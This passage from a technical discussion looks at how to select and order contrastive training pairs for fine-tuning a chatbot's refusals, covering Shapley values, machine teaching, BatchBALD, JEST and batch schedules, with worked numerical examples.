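A more direct way to keep contrastive pairs is to treat each pair as one item, so that the selection includes both halves or neither. The pair's value is then what the two examples contribute jointly. In the earlier dataset of 100 equally valuable pairs, selecting 100 examples with random tie-breaking gave about 249 points, while ranking whole pairs gives 500.

Example B shows that pairing doesn't remove the need to account for redundancy. If $a_1$ and $b_1$ form one unit and $a_2$ and $b_2$ another, either unit alone supplies the 10 points, so each has a Shapley value of 5, or 2.5 per example. With room for three examples, ranking by value per example still picks $c$ and $d$, which leaves no room for a pair and gives a total of 9. Greedy selection over units reaches 16. It takes $c$ first for 6 points, then a pair, because the pair adds 5 points per example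 and $d$ would add only 3.

Units of different sizes create a packing problem. In Example A, with room for two examples, the same greedy rule takes $c$ first, which leaves no room for the pair. It ends with $c$ and $d$ for 9 points, although the pair alone is worth 10. Taking the better of the greedy result and the best single unit fixes this case, and in a large selection one badly fitting pair matters little. Zhang and colleagues faced a larger version of the problem when selecting among 15 bundles of 50 examples, because a buyer had to take each bundle whole. Mixture-then-Select reached at least 89% of the best possible utility at every budget and selected the best choice in 58% of cases.

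Treating pairs as units is easy when someone wrote them as pairs. For example, López-Ávila and colleagues' generator made each harmless request from a particular harmful one, so an identifier would be enough to record the link. Some pairs overlap. In certain XSTest categories, two harmless prompts share one unsafe contrast. A greedy method could select the unsafe prompt with either harmless one, then consider the other harmless prompt on its own.

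Partners are much harder to find in data that nobody wrote in pairs. A pool of 10,000 examples has about 50 million possible pairs, and measuring one interaction directly takes four training runs. A developer could consider only each example's ten nearest neighbours with a different response, and use gradients to estimate the interactions. That would leave at most 100,000 candidate pairs, but people would still have to check that the labels were right. The search also covers only groups of two, and larger groups can be much harder to find, as the theorem about hidden groups shows.

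Treating contrastive examples as fixed units has drawbacks even when the pairs are known. If a dataset has eight interchangeable refusals for one permitted request, a developer needs only one of the refusals, but a fixed unit would keep all nine examples together. A single score for a pair can also hide a wrong label in one half. A selection method should therefore be able to split a unit when there is evidence that part of it is redundant or wrong.

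After scoring a unit, a developer may still need a score for each half, for example to pay contributors. *SCARV* (2026) describes a general procedure for groups of near-duplicates, which combines the scores in each group into a group score and uses it to adjust each member's score. This is meant to make rankings more stable between random seeds, but most of the improvement came from taking the median over several training runs. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the average correlation between rankings based on training loss was 0.33 for the original scores, 0.633 after taking medians, and 0.640 after adding the group step.

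This procedure would help keep the two halves of a contrastive pair next to each other in a ranking. But it starts from individual scores, so if both halves score zero alone, combining them still gives zero. A developer would need to measure the pair's joint value first and then divide it. They could divide it equally, or by Shapley value if they also tested each half alone. In the lopsided version of Example C, the Shapley values were 3 for the refused member and 7 for the permitted one. These unequal scores can't split the pair, because the selection has already kept or dropped it as a whole.

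## What do curriculum and teaching methods offer?

Machine teaching starts from the rule a learner should end up with and finds the smallest set of examples that conveys it, which for a simple boundary is a contrastive pair. Data selection instead looks for a good subset of an existing pool of examples.

### The smallest lesson

In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) say that a set of labelled examples teaches a rule if no other rule the learner might adopt fits them all. The teaching dimension of a collection of rules is the fewest examples a teacher can use to teach its hardest rule.

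Take ten requests, ordered from the most harmless to the most harmful. A chatbot should answer the first five and refuse the rest. Suppose the learner considers only rules that answer everything up to some point and refuse everything after it, which gives 11 possible rules. Seeing the fifth request answered rules out the five rules that refuse too much, and seeing the sixth refused rules out the five that answer too much, so only the correct rule is left. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, use the same kind of threshold problem and point out that this pair is the smallest possible lesson. (The two rules that treat all requests alike need only one example.)

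Each half of the pair helps very little on its own. Suppose the learner picks at random among the rules that fit its examples. With no examples, it gets 72.7% of the ten requests right on average. The table shows how much each request adds to that average, and each request's scores when all ten are in the data.

| Requests | Points added alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th and 6th (next to the line) | 2.3 each | 5 each | 5.8 each |
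| 4th and 7th | 4.4 each | 0 | 3.5 each |
| 3rd and 8th | 4.8 each | 0 | 2.3 each |
| 2nd and 9th | 3.9 each | 0 | 1.4 each |
| 1st and 10th (clearest) | 2.3 each | 0 | 0.6 each |

When each request is scored by how well the learner does with it alone, the two requests next to the line tie for last with the two clearest ones. Choosing two examples by this score would keep the 3rd and 8th requests, and the learner would get 88% right. Leave-one-out and Shapley both rank the two requests next to the line highest, and training on that pair gives 100%. So ordinary per-example scores can find a contrastive pair when the data contain one boundary and no duplicates.

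The two examples are complementary in accuracy but not in the number of wrong rules they exclude, since each excludes five and together they exclude ten. Goldman and Kearns show that finding the shortest lesson is the same problem as covering a list of objects with as few sets as possible. The objects are the wrong rules, and each set contains the rules that one example excludes. This problem is hard to solve exactly, but repeatedly adding the example that excludes the most remaining wrong rules gives a lesson within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. Here that method finds the pair in two steps. Choosing examples by accuracy would start with the 3rd or 8th request and reach only 90% with two examples.

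This suggests scoring examples by the wrong rules they exclude. But someone would have to list those rules, which is easy for ten ordered requests but infeasible for all the wrong rules a language model might learn.

A rule with several conditions needs several contrastive pairs, which can share an example. Suppose a chatbot should refuse a request only if it asks for instructions, following them would injure someone, and the setting is real. Goldman and Kearns's construction uses one refused request that meets all three conditions and three permitted requests that each drop a different condition. If the learner might also think that the absence of some detail matters, it also needs a second refusal with all the irrelevant details reversed. The three permitted requests all depend on the same refusal, so splitting the data into separate pairs would either duplicate the refusal or leave two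 permitted requests without a partner.

Some rules take far more examples to teach. Suppose the learner considers the rule "answer everything" and, for each possible request, the rule "answer everything except this request". Teaching it to answer everything then takes an example of every request.

### What the teacher has to know

The two-example lesson assumes that the teacher knows exactly where the line is and which rules the learner considers. It also assumes that the learner never contradicts an example and that every label is correct.

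Two examples can bracket a threshold on a continuous scale as tightly as the teacher likes, though they can't locate it exactly. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares the number of examples a learner needs to locate a threshold within 0.001. It needs about 1,000 if they are random, about 10 if it can choose which inputs to ask about, and two if a teacher who knows the answer chooses them.

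However many features there are, two examples are also enough for a support vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the closest examples on each side. But the line between the two examples has to cross the intended boundary at a right angle, with the boundary halfway along it, so the examples can differ only in the features that determine the label.

Close pairs are especially sensitive to accidental differences. The two-feature pair from earlier, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$, gives exactly the right boundary. If the permitted member's shared wording is slightly different, at $(0.9, -0.1)$, the boundary tilts by 27 degrees. The same change in a pair ten times further apart on the detail, $(1, 1)$ and $(0.9, -1)$, tilts it by only 3 degrees. Someone writing a near-identical counterpart therefore has to be more careful to avoid these differences than someone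 writing a loose one.

The best training examples can also depend on the training algorithm. Zhu and colleagues give the example of teaching a line through the origin. Ordinary least squares can learn the line from one point on it, but ridge regression shrinks its estimate towards zero, so the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate.

### Batches chosen for information

Active learning helps a developer choose which unlabelled prompts would be most useful to pay people to label. BALD, a method from 2011, considers many plausible versions of the model and scores each prompt by how much its label would help identify the right version. The score is high when each version makes a confident prediction but the predictions differ.

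Taking the prompts with the highest BALD scores tends to select near-copies. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the whole batch instead:

$$I(y_1, \dots, y_b;\, \omega) = H(y_1, \dots, y_b) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(y_1, \dots, y_b \mid \omega)\big]$$

Here $\omega$ stands for the model's parameters, $y_1$ to $y_b$ are the unknown labels, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The method builds the batch greedily.

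The batch score can penalise overlap between examples, but it can't reward complementary ones. Kirsch and colleagues prove that the batch score has diminishing returns and never exceeds the sum of the individual BALD scores. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) shows that the difference between that sum and the batch score is exactly the amount by which the labels predict one another.

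BatchBALD can still be useful for choosing contrastive pairs. Suppose three rules are equally likely: refuse anything containing "kill", refuse only requests to hurt people, or answer everything. The labels for the question about killing a person and the question about killing a Python process would each give 0.92 bits of information about which rule is correct. Together they would give 1.58 bits, less than the sum of 1.84, so BatchBALD treats them as slightly redundant. But after it selects one, the other still adds 0.67 bits, while a paraphrase of the first adds nothing. A penalty based on wording could treat the counterpart and the paraphrase alike, whereas BatchBALD compares the information their labels would add. It would still select an unrelated prompt before the counterpart if that prompt's label added 0.92 bits.

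Complementarity can reappear when the goal is to learn about something more specific than the parameters. Suppose a developer wants to know whether two requests need different responses, and all four combinations of labels are equally likely. Neither label alone provides any information about this, but the two together determine the answer. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) discusses this kind of case, where a method that adds one example at a time can miss the useful pair. The paper's main guarantees don't cover the case because they assume diminishing returns. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) notes that the gain from labels that are already known usually isn't submodular either. Safety data normally come with labels, so BatchBALD's guarantee doesn't carry over to choosing among safety examples.

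The experiments mostly show that avoiding near-copies helps. On a version of MNIST with three slightly different copies of every digit, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD performed well. On ordinary MNIST, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD.

The joint score is hard to estimate for larger batches because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with batch size. Kirsch and Gal (2021), in *PowerEvaluationBALD*, report that with batches of only about 10, the estimates soon get so poor that later choices are essentially random. In their initial experiments on duplicated MNIST digits, they got better results than BatchBALD by scoring examples individually and sampling them with probabilities that favour high scores. If this sampling can replace the joint score, the joint score probably does little more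 than spread out the selection.

### Joint example selection

JEST (joint example selection) can favour examples for how they combine in a batch. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed it for models that learn to match images with captions (*Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, 2024). These models train on a contrastive loss, which pulls each image towards its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. The loss on an image therefore depends on which other examples are in the batch.

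JEST extends learnability, the current model's loss minus a reference model's loss, from single examples to batches. It works as follows:

1. Draw a large "super-batch", for example 163,840 image-caption pairs, from which to keep 32,768.
2. Sample a first chunk of 2,048 pairs, favouring those with high learnability on their own.
3. Rescore each remaining pair by its conditional learnability, which is its learnability when the pairs selected so far are also in the batch.
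4. Sample another 2,048 using the new scores, and repeat until the batch has 16 chunks.
5. Train on the batch, then start again with a new super-batch.

Suppose a photo of a dog catching a ball and one of a dog catching a frisbee each have a learnability of 0.1 alone, but the current model confuses their captions, which adds 0.8 to each photo's score when both are in the batch. Their joint score is 1.8, while two unrelated photos with scores of 0.5 each have a joint score of 1.0. Individual scoring would favour the unrelated photos, but once JEST had selected one dog photo, it would score the other at 1.7. If the reference model also confused the captions, the confusion would add nothing to the score.

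With sixteen chunks, JEST found batches about as learnable as those from a brute-force search with thousands of steps. It needed up to 13 times fewer training iterations to match a standard model trained on 40 billion examples. Scoring so many candidates takes a lot of computation, though, and the roughly tenfold reduction in total computation comes from a variant that scores images at low resolution.

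The headline figures also depend on the reference model, which Evans and colleagues trained on carefully filtered data. JEST improved performance over ordinary training by 2.7% with a strongly filtered reference set and by 0.3% with a weakly filtered one. Comparing joint selection with individual scoring under the same learnability measure gives better evidence for joint selection. As JEST discarded more of each super-batch, up to 90%, its advantage over random batches grew to as much as 6%, while individual scoring showed no such growth.

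### Why JEST doesn't transfer directly to fine-tuning

In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a batch is the sum of the losses on its examples. How well a model predicts the refusal of one request doesn't depend on which other requests are in the batch, so an example's conditional learnability is the same as its individual learnability. Steps 3 and 4 then change nothing, and JEST becomes individual scoring, which tends to split pairs.

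The examples still interact, but through training. In the two-feature model that leaned towards answering, one step on the permitted member raised the refused member's loss. A batch score computed before that step can't include the change. Measuring that change requires either a trial step or an estimate such as Heo and colleagues' interaction term.

A developer could also add a loss that compares examples, as Lu and colleagues' contrastive refinement and the contrastive part of GOAL do for harmful and harmless prompts. A harmless prompt would then have high conditional learnability if the model confuses it with a harmful one already in the batch. This looks like the most natural way to use JEST for safety data, provided the reference model can tell the two prompts apart.

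Later work has mostly stayed with images and text. *Active Data Curation Effectively Distills Large-Scale Multimodal Models* (2024) uses reference models larger than the model being trained, so selecting data also passes on some of their knowledge. *ELIP* (2025) applies JEST-style selection to image retrieval and reports that it helped when the researchers also fine-tuned the part of the model that scores matches.

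Sharifi (2024), in *Optimizing Data Curation through Spectral Analysis and Joint Batch Selection (SALN)*, tried a version of JEST on ordinary image classification, where the loss is a sum over examples. Its test accuracy was lower than that of standard training on CIFAR-10 (77.7% vs. 82.6%) but higher on a dataset of cat and dog breeds (87.6% vs. 82.0%). These results are weak evidence either way, because they come from one small model and the JEST version trained on only part of each batch. They do show that the large gains on image-caption data don't automatically carry over.

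### Clear cases first or close pairs first?

A lesson based on the teaching dimension relies mainly on examples next to the boundary between categories, while curriculum learning starts with clear cases. To test which approach people use, Khan and colleagues asked 31 people to teach a robot which everyday objects someone can pick up with one hand. Each person taught with photos they had first arranged from least to most graspable. Twenty started with the most graspable object, six started with the least, and nobody started near their own boundary.

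Khan and colleagues explain this with a learner that doesn't know which feature matters. Each of its possible rules is a threshold on one feature, and it picks at random among the rules that fit. The teacher shows one example from each side of the line, at positions $a$ and $b$ on the relevant feature, which runs from 0 to 1 with the line at 1/2. The two examples also differ by a total of $c$ on all the irrelevant features. The learner's expected error is then

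$$\frac{(\tfrac12 - b)^2 + (a - \tfrac12)^2 + c}{2\,(a - b + c)}$$

The table gives this error for three choices of pair.

| Irrelevant difference, $c$ | Pair right at the line | Best possible pair | Clearest pair (0 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | near 0% | near 0% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 18% | 27% |
| 3 (typical of random examples with 10 features) | 50% | 44% | 44% |

A pair of examples close to the boundary teaches the most if the two match on every irrelevant feature, and nothing if they don't. Very few thresholds on the relevant feature fall between two such close examples, so if they also differ in irrelevant ways, almost every rule that separates them relies on an irrelevant feature. The result is extreme because the learner picks rules at random, but the underlying problem is realistic. For example, López-Ávila and colleagues' pairs may allow the shortcut "refuse commands", which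 is a rule of this kind.

More examples reduce the problem, because an irrelevant feature is unlikely to keep matching the labels. With 10 features and four random examples on each side, the expected irrelevant difference falls from 3 to about 0.03. The best positions for the next pair move from 0.06 and 0.94 to about 0.39 and 0.61. Loosely matched pairs should therefore come after clear cases, but minimally edited pairs can come at any point.

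### Same batch or separate stages

Language models train in steps, so an example's effect depends on what came before it, unlike in an algorithm that fits all its data at once. The schedules below show how much order matters in the two-feature logistic regression. Each starts from zero weights and uses each member of the pair ten times, with a step size of 1.

| Schedule | Probability of refusing the harmful request | Probability of refusing the harmless request |
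|---|---|---|
| Both members in every batch | 52% | 48% |
| All refused steps, then all permitted steps | 14% | 12% |
| All permitted steps, then all refused steps | 88% | 86% |

When each batch contains both members of a contrastive pair, the model responds correctly to both requests from the first training step. If the two are instead trained in separate stages, the model's response to both depends mostly on the last stage.

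Putting both members of a pair in the same batch matters less if the steps are small. Alternating between single members made the model switch back and forth at a step size of 1, but at 0.01, one step on the refused member followed by one on the permitted member was enough to get both right. Fine-tuning typically uses small steps, so shuffling the pairs thoroughly may work about as well, though training on refused and permitted members in long separate stages would still be risky.

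Experiments on language models are less informative about this than the simple example. Lu and colleagues got good results from a contrastive stage before safety training, but that stage changed the loss as well as the order, so we can't attribute the gain to order. Zbib and colleagues found no clear benefit from order in their Arabic experiments, but those experiments had no matched pairs to keep together.
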